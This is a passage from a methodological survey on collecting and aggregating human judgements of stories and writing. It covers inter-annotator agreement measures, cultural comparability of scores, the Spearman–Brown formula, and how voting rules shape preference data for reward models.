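A shared rubric doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Ochieng and colleagues gave all five communities the same scale from 0 to 100. Xichangana judges in Mozambique gave their stories an average of 24.5, while five AI judges scored the same stories between 60 and 69. The stories may have been worse, the judges may have found the Portuguese grating, or they may have been strict. Each community judged only its own stories, so we can't separate these explanations, and Ochieng and colleagues warn against comparing the scores.

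*Beyond Correctness* has the same problem. Its chosen texts average 2.91 in English and 2.56 in Chinese, and its rejected texts average 1.60 and 1.12. These averages alone don't show that models write better in English, because the Chinese annotators may have been stricter. Such a difference in strictness would leave most preference labels unchanged, since both texts in a pair are in the same language and would be judged equally strictly.

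The most direct way to check whether two groups score alike is to have both score the same texts, called anchor items. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* paid Indian and Nigerian readers of the same English stories $1.30 per four-minute judgement. If the groups read in different languages, the anchors need translating, and half should be written originally in each language so that neither group always reads translations. At $1.30 per judgement, having three readers in each group score 40 anchors would cost $312, much less than good literary translation.

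| Result on the anchors | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| One group scores everything about 0.4 lower | That group is stricter | Adjust for the gap before comparing averages |
| Each group marks down the other's texts | Unfamiliar conventions, or poor translations | Add notes, or use only local readers |
| The groups rank the texts differently | Different standards | Report the groups separately |

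If the gap between the groups typically varies by 0.8 points from text to text, 40 anchors are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.25 points. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 0.4 but not one of 0.1.

Bilingual raters can help show, without translations, how much of a score gap between languages comes from using different teams. Suppose one team scores English texts, another scores Chinese texts, and the English scores average 0.4 higher. Bilingual raters then rescore 50 texts in each language and find a gap of only 0.1. About 0.3 of the original gap would then come from the teams, provided the bilingual raters apply one standard in both languages. They may not, since someone who studied literature in London might bring that training to Chinese fiction. Using several bilingual raters educated in different places helps reduce this risk.

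Measurement-invariance tests are statistical checks on whether a set of scores works in the same way in two groups. They need separate scores for several criteria, such as plot, character, language and originality, and usually at least a few hundred texts per group. They ask, in order:

1. Do the same criteria rise and fall together in both groups? If originality goes with high scores elsewhere in one group but not in the other, the groups mean different things by quality.
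2. Does the same improvement in a text raise each criterion by the same amount? If not, one group is using a narrower part of the scale, and a gap of 1 means more there.
3. Do equally good texts get the same score on each criterion? If two sets of texts match on everything except plot, and one group scores plot half a point lower, that group may be applying a stricter idea of plot.

These tests cannot distinguish a group that is half a point stricter on every criterion from a group that received worse texts, so scores can pass all three checks and still not be comparable. Anchors or bilingual raters can reveal this kind of strictness.

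### Who can speak for a culture

Critics often object that one or two annotators can't represent a culture. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, find this fault in 16 of the 21 benchmarks in their table. The count is based on their own reading of the benchmarks and doesn't measure the harm, but Altinisik and colleagues' data support the concern. Each of their 50 most disputed replies received both a 1 and a 5, and both annotators nearly always gave coherent reasons. Many disagreed about whether a good reply should take an explicit Arab-Islamic position or present several views fairly. Averaging their scores gives a 3, the score for a neutral reply, which doesn't reflect either annotator's opinion.

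The objection is right about taste but weaker about facts. One Xhosa speaker is enough to catch a text that mistakes a dance for a food, and two experienced storytellers can probably explain how a refrain works. A project can therefore rely on a few people for its notes and error checks, but not for its preferences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also object to using countries as stand-ins for cultures. One benchmark they criticise puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. Ochieng and colleagues avoided this by recruiting Kikuyu and Luo judges separately, although both groups live in Kenya. A reader's country matters when a story refers to law or schooling, for example, but for most stories language, region and familiarity with the genre are better grounds for choosing a reader.

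The most serious objection for fiction is that guidelines can themselves introduce stereotypes into the data. If a note tells annotators that tales from a tradition have refrains, they may mark down a good tale without one. A model trained on their scores would then put a refrain in every such tale, along with other stock details such as a wise grandmother or a local dish. Ochieng and colleagues' judges made a similar complaint about stories in which a Kikuyu name seemed "thrown in" to an otherwise generic plot.

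The choice of prompts can have a similar effect. Altinisik and colleagues chose topics on which Arab and Western expectations differ sharply. This suits their test, but a model trained only on such cases could wrongly learn that Arab and Western expectations always differ.

Careful wording reduces the risk. A note should permit a convention without requiring it, which is why the sample reads "usually returns" and not "must return". The rubric can also reward depth over labels, as in *CSWBench* (2026), where three bilingual postgraduates rated stories that mix Chinese and English. A story that merely labels a character's identity scores low, and one that connects that identity closely to the character's experience scores higher. Before using a note, a project can test it on an excellent story that comes from the tradition but follows none of the listed conventions. If annotators who have read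 the note score that story lower than those who haven't, the note needs rewriting.

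## Measuring agreement between annotators

After collecting judgements, a project team needs to know whether another group of similar annotators would have given the same ones. The usual evidence is how often the existing annotators agree. Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label, averaged over every pair if there are more than two annotators. In the invented example about the noisy neighbour, two annotators prefer story A and one prefers story B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so raw agreement on that item is one third.

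Raw agreement can seem acceptable even when annotators aren't paying attention, because two people choosing between two stories at random agree half the time. Researchers therefore usually report a measure that corrects for chance.

### Four measures and when to use them

Cohen's kappa is for two annotators:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two annotators would match if each chose at random but kept their usual rate of choosing each label. If there are two labels and both annotators pick each one half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. A kappa of 0.17 means the annotators got 17% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, not that they agreed on 17% more items than expected by chance.

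Fleiss's kappa applies the same formula to three or more votes per item, and different people can judge different items. Observed agreement is the share of vote pairs that match on each item, averaged over all items. In a two-to-one vote, one of the three pairs matches, so the share is one third. Chance agreement comes from squaring each label's share of all votes and adding the results.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

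α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two labels for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole dataset. For choices, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. For scores, researchers often use the squared difference, so a disagreement between 0 and 3 counts nine times as much as one between 2 and 3.

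The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts themselves:

ICC = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance between annotators scoring the same text)

| Data | Suitable measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The same two people judge every pair of texts | Cohen's kappa | Allows for each person's habits |
| Every pair gets the same number of votes, from changing annotators | Fleiss's kappa | Doesn't need the same people throughout |
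| Every text gets the same number of ordered scores | ICC | Near misses count less than large gaps |
| Some ratings are missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Uses every item with at least two labels |

### When one answer is much more common

Two annotators can agree on 80 of 100 pairs and have a kappa of 0.60 or −0.11, depending on how often each picks A:

| | Each picks A 50 times | Each picks A 90 times |
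|---|---|---|
| Both pick A | 40 | 80 |
| Both pick B | 40 | 0 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

In the second case, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about −0.11. This is the prevalence problem, but the negative kappa is still informative, because the two annotators never agree on a B. A project can show this by reporting agreement for each label separately. Here, 160 of the annotators' 180 choices of A matched the other person's choice (89%), but none of their 20 choices of B did.

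For preference pairs, the size of the problem depends on what A and B stand for. If A is always a human-written story and B a model's, the −0.11 means that both annotators usually prefer the human story but don't agree on the exceptions. If the project labels the stories "left" and "right" and shuffles their positions, each annotator picks "left" about half the time, and the same votes give a kappa of about 0.60. The left–right kappa is the better guide to how reliable a preference dataset is, while the human–model kappa shows whether annotators recognise the same exceptions. A project should state which one it used.

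Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with real stories in *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives*. Their "Frankentexts" consist mostly of passages that a language model copied from human-written books and joined together. Three freelance annotators read 30 of these stories and judged whether each was relevant to its prompt and coherent, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

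The reported agreement rates fit the share of individual votes that matched the majority. That share can't fall below 67% when three people choose between two answers, so it makes agreement look high. The rates also make it possible to work out how often two annotators agreed with each other:

| Question | Votes matching the majority | Two annotators agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
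| Relevant to the prompt? | 92% | 84% | 84% | 0.04 |
| Coherent? | 83% | 67% | 59% | 0.19 |
| Written by a person or an AI? | 74% | 49% | 52% | −0.08 |

Pham and colleagues attribute the low kappas to lopsided answers. That explains the result for relevance well, where all three annotators agreed on 23 of the 30 stories but about nine votes in ten were "yes". It doesn't explain the result for authorship, where the answers split 61 to 39 and two annotators still agreed slightly less often than expected by chance. They were probably guessing, or looking for different signs of AI.

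In *The Next Chapter*, a group of in-house annotators gave identical scores more often for fluency than for any other criterion, but the correlation between their fluency scores was rather low. Nearly all the scores were 4 or 5, which left little variation for the correlation to measure.

Some measures give higher values because they do not correct for chance agreement. *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge* (Alam, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement of 0.84 for translations, summaries and other texts with an average score of 4.33 out of 5. Its index compares the spread of the scores with the largest possible spread. Two annotators who each chose between 4 and 5 by tossing a coin would score 0.97 on such an index and about 0 on alpha, so the 0.84 is not comparable with an alpha of 0.84.

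### How many judges each item needs

An average of several judges can be reliable even when no single judge is, because individual errors and tastes partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges when one judge has reliability r:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Solving for k gives the number of judges needed to reach a target reliability R:

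k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

If single-rater reliability is 0.41 and the target reliability is 0.8, the number of judges needed per item, k, is 0.8 × 0.59 / (0.41 × 0.2), or 5.8, which rounds up to six. If single-rater reliability is 0.08, each item needs 46 judges.

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on a dataset in which 13 people had rated how similar the two words were in each of 353 pairs. One person's ratings had a reliability of 0.59, and the average of all 13 had a reliability of 0.95. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. The averages from these two sets had an alpha of 0.94, which the formula predicted closely from only two ratings per pair.

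A single rater's scores can be much less reliable than the average of many raters' scores. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 66 people rated how sarcastic synthetic speech sounded. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.15 for one listener and 0.92 for the average of all 66.

The calculation uses the kappas of the trained writers (0.41) and general readers (0.08) in the imitation contest as reliabilities. This is an approximation, because the formula is for the ICC. Most projects label preference pairs by majority vote, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent formula for majority votes.

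An invented case gives an idea of the error. Suppose that 70% of readers prefer one of the two stories in every pair, and that this story is equally often on the left and on the right. Two separate panels of readers then vote on the same pairs:

| Readers in each panel | Kappa between the panels' majority verdicts | Spearman–Brown estimate | Verdicts for the more popular story |
|---|---|---|---|
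| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 78% |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 92% |

The estimate is close enough for planning. A project that needs a more exact figure can have two separate panels judge a sample of its items, as Wong and Paritosh did.

The last column matters for anyone testing a reward model, because even a model that always picks the story most readers prefer would score only about 78% against the majority verdicts of three readers. A developer who doesn't know this might spend months trying to improve the model when the remaining errors are in the labels.

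Hiring many general readers is not necessarily cheaper than hiring a few experts. At the contest's rate of $7.50 per comparison, six trained writers cost $45 per pair. At $15 an hour, 46 general readers who each spend four minutes on the pair cost $46. The two groups' average judgments would be about equally repeatable but would reflect different tastes.

### Typical values

Spangher and colleagues compiled published figures on how well people agree when judging text by more than 700 criteria. They used a language model to search for studies and check the figures. In the largest group, which had 679 criteria, agreement was below 0.40 for 53% and at least 0.80 for only 4%. These percentages are rough because a single study of expert craft tests accounts for more than a third of the low results, and many of the studies measured something only loosely related to the criterion.

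The individual studies are more informative, but some report agreement for a single judge and others for the average of several. In *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*, Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) had three crowd workers score each of 1,056 stories, most of them written by early language models. The ICC for the average of the three scores ranged from 0.28 for surprise to 0.56 for complexity. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one worker's scores would have a reliability of only 0.11 to 0.30. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) reports somewhat higher agreement for averaged scores on the logic, completeness and narrative quality of retold stories.

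Agreement about humour depends heavily on the question annotators are asked. In *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017), alpha was 0.57 for whether a tweet was meant to be humorous and 0.16 for how funny it was. Among the 11 busiest annotators, who had each labelled over a thousand tweets, both figures were higher, at 0.63 and 0.26, but the gap remained. Practice may have helped, or more careful people may have stayed longer. An English dataset described in *Don't Take it Personally* (2022) had 1,821 annotators aged 18 to 70, and they agreed even less about how funny its texts were.

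The table also includes *OpenMEVA* (2021), which tests automatic story evaluation; *HumorRank* (2026), which ranks models by their jokes; and *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010), which combines the results of 48 studies of peer review.

| What people judged | Agreement | Judges and items | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories: six qualities, from relevance to complexity | ICC 0.28–0.56 for an average of three (about 0.11–0.30 for one) | 3 crowd workers per story, 1,056 stories | Chhun and colleagues |
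| Stories: logic, completeness and narrative quality | ICC 0.36–0.67 for an average of three (about 0.16–0.40 for one) | 3 annotators, 200 texts | *Retell, Reward, Repeat* |
| Stories: quality | α 0.71–0.77 | 2,000 machine-written stories | *OpenMEVA* |
| Stories: pass-or-fail tests of craft | κ 0.27–0.66 | 3 experts per story, 48 stories | Spangher and colleagues |
| Stories: two compared on plot, language and other qualities | α 0.52–0.81 | 3 annotators, 20 pairs | Pham and colleagues |
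| Humour: how funny a tweet is | α 0.16 | Crowd annotators, Spanish tweets | *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* |
| Humour: how funny a short text is | α 0.12 | 20 raters per text, 10,000 texts | Spangher and colleagues |
| Humour: which of two jokes is better | α 0.42 | 3 people, 90 pairs | *HumorRank* |
| Humour: how original a joke is | κ 0.19 | 3 comedians, 240 jokes | Spangher and colleagues |
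| Arguments: quality of public comments | Weighted κ 0.14–0.20 | 84 comments | Spangher and colleagues |
| Arguments: expert ratings of quality | α up to 0.22 | 7 raters | Spangher and colleagues |
| Peer review: quality of manuscripts | Mean ICC 0.34, mean κ 0.17 | 48 studies, 19,443 manuscripts | Bornmann and colleagues |

(Figures credited to Spangher and colleagues come from their compilation, not from the original papers.)

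The peer-review figures are a useful comparison when annotators show low agreement about stories. Reviewers are experts who usually spend hours on a text, yet with an ICC of 0.34, a journal would need eight of them per manuscript for their average rating to reach a reliability of 0.8. Bornmann and colleagues also found that studies of more manuscripts reported lower agreement. Small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, so a high figure from a few dozen items is somewhat suspect. The same caution applies to the agreement Pham and colleagues measured on 20 pairs of stories.

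*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* disputes the view that peer review is unreliable. Reviewers at one German journal seldom disagreed about acceptance, and versions of kappa that are less affected by prevalence showed substantial agreement. This is a fair objection to the mean kappa of 0.17 but a weaker one to the low ICCs, which come from many journals. However, an ICC also falls when the manuscripts are all of similar quality.

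### Finding the cause of disagreement

Low agreement can come from carelessness, unclear guidelines, ambiguous items or different tastes, and each calls for a different response. The cause is hard to identify from scores alone. For example, in one human-written story in Chhun and colleagues' data, the narrator has spent 3,000 years of the afterlife fighting raccoons, skunks and opossums. Three crowd workers rated the story's coherence 5, 2 and 4 out of 5, and its complexity 1, 3 and 4.

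The worker who gave the story a 2 for coherence may have skimmed it, taken "coherence" to mean a conventional plot, found the opening confusing or disliked this kind of story. Chhun and colleagues rejected judgements made in under 30 seconds and asked workers to name the first character, but a worker could pass both checks after reading one paragraph.

To measure carelessness, a project can have annotators judge some pairs again after a week or two, with the order within each pair reversed. If all annotators had the same taste and made only occasional slips, they would agree with one another about as often as with their own earlier choices. If they instead repeat their own choices 82% of the time but agree with one another only 64% of the time, slips can't explain the difference. With chance agreement at 50%, these figures correspond to kappas of 0.64 and 0.28. Dividing 0.28 by 0.64 gives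 about 0.44, the kappa that would remain without slips, so two annotators' underlying preferences match on about 72% of pairs.

Repeated pairs are an imperfect check for carelessness, because annotators may remember what they chose, and someone who always picks the longer story will be perfectly consistent without reading either. The project may also have caused the carelessness. *Re3* (2022), a study of long machine-written stories, told annotators to "quickly read or skim" two lengthy passages so that they could evaluate more of them. Agreement was low on most comparisons, as the researchers had expected.

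Asking annotators to write down the reasons for their judgments is the best way to find unclear guidelines. Project staff can collect one or two sentences from each annotator on about 50 disputed pairs and sort them by how the annotator understood the question. If one annotator uses "original" to describe the plot and another uses it to describe the prose, the guideline needs a definition or two separate questions. If both mention the same cold ending but only one admires it, a clearer guideline won't resolve the disagreement.

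Ambiguous items are texts that people can reasonably read in more than one way, or pairs in which the stories are about equally good. When ambiguity causes disagreement, the disagreement tends to cluster on particular items, whoever judges them. *HumorRank* offers a possible example. Two LLM judges had an alpha of 0.66 across 25,200 comparisons of jokes, but only 0.51 on 90 pairs that the researchers had picked because both jokes were funny. With so few pairs, some of the drop could be chance.

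Private votes before and after a discussion can help to show why annotators disagree about a pair of stories. If annotators discover that they had understood an ending differently, and their votes then converge, the text was ambiguous. If they change their votes in both directions without learning anything new, the two stories are probably too close to separate. Some people change their minds whenever they are asked again, so the project should also collect second votes on a random half of the disputed pairs without discussion, and treat only the difference between the halves as evidence of the discussion's effect.

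Different tastes show up as groups of annotators who agree within their own group but often disagree with other groups. Suppose a large pool contains two groups of equal size, where people in the same group agree on 80% of pairs and people in different groups agree on 40%. Overall agreement is about 60%, which gives a kappa of 0.20 and could be mistaken for carelessness, but kappa within each group is 0.60. A project that dismissed everyone who often disagreed with the majority would remove whichever group happened to be smaller.

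To find such groups, a project can calculate agreement for every two annotators and run a clustering program on the results. The annotators must have judged many of the same pairs. With 50 pairs in common, the agreement between two people can easily be 14 percentage points too high or too low, and clustering programs will find groups even in random votes. The project should therefore form the groups using half the pairs and check that they hold in the other half.

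If they do, the next step is to find out what the members share. Background traits may not reveal much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of grant applications to four Norwegian funders. Reviewers of the same gender disagreed less, but most of the traits and procedures studied had only small effects. For fiction, the reading histories collected during screening may be more useful.

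Carelessness should come first in this process, since random votes can hide both ambiguous items and differences in taste.

### Why no single threshold fits taste

Many researchers use fixed thresholds for alpha. *OpenMEVA* gives typical ones: values below 0.67 are not good, values from 0.67 to 0.8 allow tentative conclusions, and values above 0.8 are reliable. These thresholds make sense when annotators are supposed to find a correct answer. For judgments of taste, a threshold of 0.8 would rule out almost every study in the table, including most of those on peer review.

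Agreement also depends on how much the texts vary in quality. Suppose annotators' scores for the same story have a standard deviation of one point. If the quality of the stories has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ICC is 2.25 / (2.25 + 1), or 0.69. If all the stories come from a good model and the standard deviation of their quality is only half a point, the ICC falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 0.20, even though the annotators are equally careful. Agreement will therefore tend to fall as models improve, and a project that has to reach 0.67 could do so by adding some very bad stories.

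The right level of agreement also depends on how a developer will use the judgements, since comparing two models requires less reliable individual votes than labelling a test set. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting reliability both for a single annotator and for the average of several, and they leave open whether the usual thresholds should apply to averages. Chhun and colleagues reject a fixed threshold and publish their methods and margins of error instead. This was sensible, since their ICC of 0.29 for coherence had a margin of error stretching from 0.10 to 0.48.

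A threshold can also do harm. A project manager who must reach 0.8 has an incentive to remove unusual readers, drop difficult stories and train everyone until they answer alike. If the project is meant to collect annotators' own views, each of these steps raises the reported agreement but makes the data worse.

High agreement also doesn't show that the judgements are valid, meaning that they measure the quality the project cares about. If every annotator picked the longer story, agreement would be perfect, but the labels would measure length. On *HumorRank*'s 90 pairs, the two LLM judges agreed with each other more (0.51) than the three people did (0.42). That small difference could be due to chance, but even a large one wouldn't show that the models were better judges of humour, because they may have learned the same habits from similar training data.

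Evidence of validity has to come from outside the panel. A project could check whether the stories its annotators chose are the ones that other readers finish, recommend or still remember a month later. In a similar comparison at the German medical journal, reviewers agreed substantially about which papers to accept, but their recommendations had no association with how often researchers later cited the papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and the reviewers may have been judging something that citations miss, but their agreement alone can't establish whether they were.

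## Combining the judgements and documenting the dataset

Once a project has several judgements on each pair, it has to turn them into training or test data. The choice of method can change which text wins and can remove a pair altogether. In the invented example about the noisy neighbour, two annotators preferred story A and the third preferred story B:

| Method | What the dataset contains for this pair |
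|---|---|
| Majority label | "A chosen" |
| Dropping disputed pairs | Nothing |
| Keeping the proportion of votes | Two-thirds for A |
| Weighting annotators | A or B, depending on how much each vote counts |
| Modelling each annotator | Two people who prefer A and one who prefers B |

### What "two of three agree" proves

*Beyond Correctness* keeps a pair only if at least two of three annotators agree on the better text. If annotators have to choose one of the two texts, this rule doesn't test agreement, because at least two of the three votes always match and every pair passes.

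A pair can fail if annotators score each text, since someone can give both the same score. Suppose three annotators score both texts at random from 0 to 3. Each annotator has 16 equally likely combinations of scores. Six favour A, six favour B and four are ties, so the chance of favouring A is 3/8. The chance that at least two annotators favour A is:

3 × (3/8)² × (5/8) + (3/8)³ = 135/512 + 27/512 = 162/512

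The chance for B is the same, so 324 of 512 random pairs, or 63%, still pass.

*Beyond Correctness* also requires a score gap of at least one point. If this means the gap between the two mean scores, it removes nearly half of the random pairs that would otherwise pass:

| Rule | Random pairs that pass |
|---|---|
| Two of three agree, forced choice | 100% |
| Two of three agree, scores from 0 to 3 | 63% |
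| Two of three agree, and the means differ by at least 1 | 35% |
| All three agree, forced choice | 25% |
| All three agree, scores from 0 to 3 | 11% |

The gap matters only when the annotators disagree about which text is better. If all three prefer the same text, each scores it at least a point higher, so the means differ by at least a point. The gap removes a pair in which two annotators prefer A by one point and the third prefers B by one point. It keeps the invented pair because the two annotators who preferred A did so strongly.

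When a project scores many texts per prompt, many pairs can pass by chance. In *Beyond Correctness*, each prompt has about 3,570 possible pairs of responses, and about 1,230 of them would pass both rules if the scores were random.

A simple check is to shuffle each annotator's scores among the responses to the same prompt, apply the rules again and count the pairs that pass. If 55% of the real pairs pass and 35% of the shuffled ones do, the annotators share some standard. If the two percentages are close, the real pairs are passing mostly by chance.

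Another option is to ask more people about disputed items. For *Beyond the Explicit* (2026), a study of harmful short videos, a team of ten gave each video three independent labels. When the labels conflicted, seven team members decided by majority vote. If 70% of people would choose one label, going from three voters to seven raises its chance of winning from 78% to 87%. But the final label doesn't show whether everybody agreed or the seven voters split four to three.

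### What disappears with the disputed pairs

Many projects discard items on which annotators disagree. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators judge each of 350 creative-writing examples and kept only the 207 on which all three agreed. If every disagreement was about which text was better, pairs of annotators agreed on about 73% of the original examples on average, compared with 100% of those in the finished test.

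This makes readers look more certain than they are. Suppose that in every pair 70% of readers prefer one of the two stories, and three readers vote:

| Treatment of the votes | Pairs kept | Labels for the more popular story | Bradley–Terry score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use every vote | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Use the majority | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Keep only unanimous pairs | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

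A reward model trained on the unanimous pairs would learn a gap three times as large as the real one.

The remaining pairs also differ in kind. Three readers all agree 73% of the time when 90% of readers prefer one story, but only 25% of the time when readers are evenly split. Most pairs with one clearly weaker story therefore remain, while most pairs that set a warm ending against a cold one are lost. A project that collected judgements to learn about differences in taste loses most of the pairs that show them.

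The divisive pairs that remain can be misleading. Suppose half the readers love warm endings and the other half dislike them. Three readers will sometimes agree about such a pair because they happen to come from the same half. The label then depends on who was working that day, but it looks as reliable as any other unanimous label.

Dropping disputed pairs makes more sense for a test that is meant to contain only clear cases. The project should then describe it as a test of clear cases and publish the disputed pairs separately.

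### Removing or weighting inconsistent annotators

A project can also look for annotators whose own judgements conflict. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two existing datasets: PRISM, the collection of scored chatbot conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful users' requests were from 0 to 100.

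Some annotators gave very different scores to text that was identical or had the same meaning. A PRISM participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100, then rated a reworded version 0. The same person's ratings of two PluriHarms requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

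Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests, because inconsistent annotators were also more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher, on average, than the other half. The paper's abstract wrongly describes this difference as the effect of filtering. If both halves made the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

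The 18.6% figure shows that filtering can change a dataset's content, but not that it makes the labels better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it improves reward models. Part of the link between consistency and strictness could also be mechanical, because someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 has little room to be inconsistent, even if they read carelessly.

Fiction has a similar problem. A reader who always chooses the happy ending will repeat those choices a month later, while one who enjoys many kinds of story may choose differently the second time if two good stories are close. A filter on consistency would keep the first reader and might remove the second, so the dataset would represent narrow tastes better than broad ones.

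Age, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a project can't screen for it in advance and has to repeat some items to detect it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

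That is enough to find people who answer at random, but not to rank everyone else. Suppose a project removes anyone who repeats fewer than 14 of 20 choices:

| How often the annotator would repeat a choice in the long run | Chance of removal |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 94% |
| 60% | 75% |
| 80% | 9% |

If 100 annotators would each repeat 80% of their choices, the rule would remove about nine of them by chance. Staff should discuss a few recent choices with an annotator before removing that person.

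Weighting is a gentler alternative. During training, the software multiplies the penalty for each judgement by a weight before adding the penalties up. A judgement with a weight of 0.5 then affects the model half as much as one with a weight of 1.

Weights can still reverse a result. If the first two annotators in the invented example have weights of 0.4 and the third has a weight of 1, story B wins with 56% of the weighted vote. A project that uses weights should report how many winners the weights changed. It should also base the weights on how consistently annotators repeat their own choices, not on how often they agree with the majority, because the latter would give less say to annotators with unusual taste.

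A developer can check whether a filter helps by training one reward model on all the votes and another on the filtered votes, then testing both on the choices of new readers. The new readers should not go through the same filter, or the test will favour the model trained on filtered votes.

### Keeping the proportion of votes

A soft label keeps the share of votes for each text. If a share p of the annotators chose A, the penalty in training is:

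−p × ln(predicted chance of A) − (1 − p) × ln(predicted chance of B)

For the invented pair, p is 2/3, and the penalty is lowest at the score gap of 0.69 given earlier. Widening the gap to 2 raises the penalty from 0.64 to 0.79. With the single label "A chosen", the same change would lower it from 0.41 to 0.13.

A project that already has several votes per pair can make soft labels without collecting more. With three votes, though, the labels are coarse, since the share for A can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A unanimous vote of three also doesn't mean that everyone would agree. A common remedy is to add one imaginary vote to each side, so that three votes to none becomes four to one, and the share falls from 100% to 80%.

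*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes the third edition of a contest on learning with disagreement, which had two tasks on four datasets. In one, teams predicted how annotators' labels would be distributed on each item, including labels on rating scales. If seven of ten people chose A, a prediction of 70% for A would score better than one of 95%, even though both favour A. In the other task, teams received an annotator's identification number and predicted that person's label.

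In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) put labelled examples into a language model's prompt and asked it to predict what a particular annotator would choose. The model did this effectively, and adding up its predictions for individuals also produced competitive predictions of the whole distribution of labels. This is encouraging for fiction, but the contest was about classifying texts, and people may be harder to predict when they compare two good stories.

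### Modelling annotators and groups

A reward model can also learn a separate score for each annotator or group. For example, it can give every text a shared score and add an adjustment for the person judging it. If the third annotator often prefers warm endings, the adjustment raises the scores of stories with warm endings for that person only. In the earlier example of groups P and Q, separate scores would preserve two strong and opposite preferences, which a pooled model turns into one mild preference.

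The method needs many judgements from each person. It also works mainly for people whose judgements were in the model's training data, as Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues found when they used annotators' ID numbers to predict labels. Sorting annotators into a few broad groups by reading habits may be more practical.

A developer who keeps each group's scores separate has to decide how to use them, which averaging would have settled by default. A chatbot could ask users what they like and apply the scores of the group with the closest tastes. A publisher might train only on scores from the group that resembles its customers. A developer who needs one model for everyone could look for stories that no group dislikes, though this may favour bland ones.

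The safest policy is to store every vote with an anonymous annotator number and create the labels afterwards. Researchers can then calculate majority labels, soft labels or weights from the raw votes, which they couldn't recover from a file of winners. Annotators' reasons are worth storing too. In an example from Wang and colleagues, people and two OpenAI models picked the same winner from two sets of advertising slogans, but o3 gave three of the people's four reasons and o3-mini gave none of them.

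Wang and colleagues then rewarded a judge model only when it chose the right text and gave at least some of the reasons people gave. A language model trained with this judge scored about 7% higher for creative writing on a public test than one whose judge had learned only from which text won.

### How well models predict these labels

The four tests of story and writing preferences in the table use labels made in very different ways. The most recent, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), ran seven mostly newer models on 526 of the pairs from *Beyond Correctness*.

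| Test | How a text wins | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Correctness* | Two of three trained annotators, plus a score gap | 50% | Ordinary reward models 52.7%; best reasoning one 81.8% in English |
| Chen and colleagues | Same labels, 526 pairs | 50% | LLM judges 51% to 64% |
| Fein and colleagues (*LitBench*) | More votes on Reddit | 50% | Best LLM judge 73%; trained reward models 78% |
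| Xia and colleagues (*StoryAlign*) | Mostly model rankings that students checked, or human authorship | 25% | Best existing model 66.3%; trained reward model 75.0% |

These figures aren't comparable, because picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two, and a label from three voters depends more on chance than a label from hundreds.

Text length is the most serious concern in *Beyond Correctness*. The standard deviation of length is 1,802 words for chosen English texts and 593 for rejected ones. The team suggests that good writing comes in many lengths while mediocre writing is more uniform. Differences between genres can't explain the gap, because both texts in a pair answer the same prompt. Some chosen texts must therefore be far longer than the rejected texts they were paired with, although the team had checked for large differences in length. The paper doesn't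 report how often the longer text in a pair was the chosen one, so some of the 81.8% may come from a preference for length.

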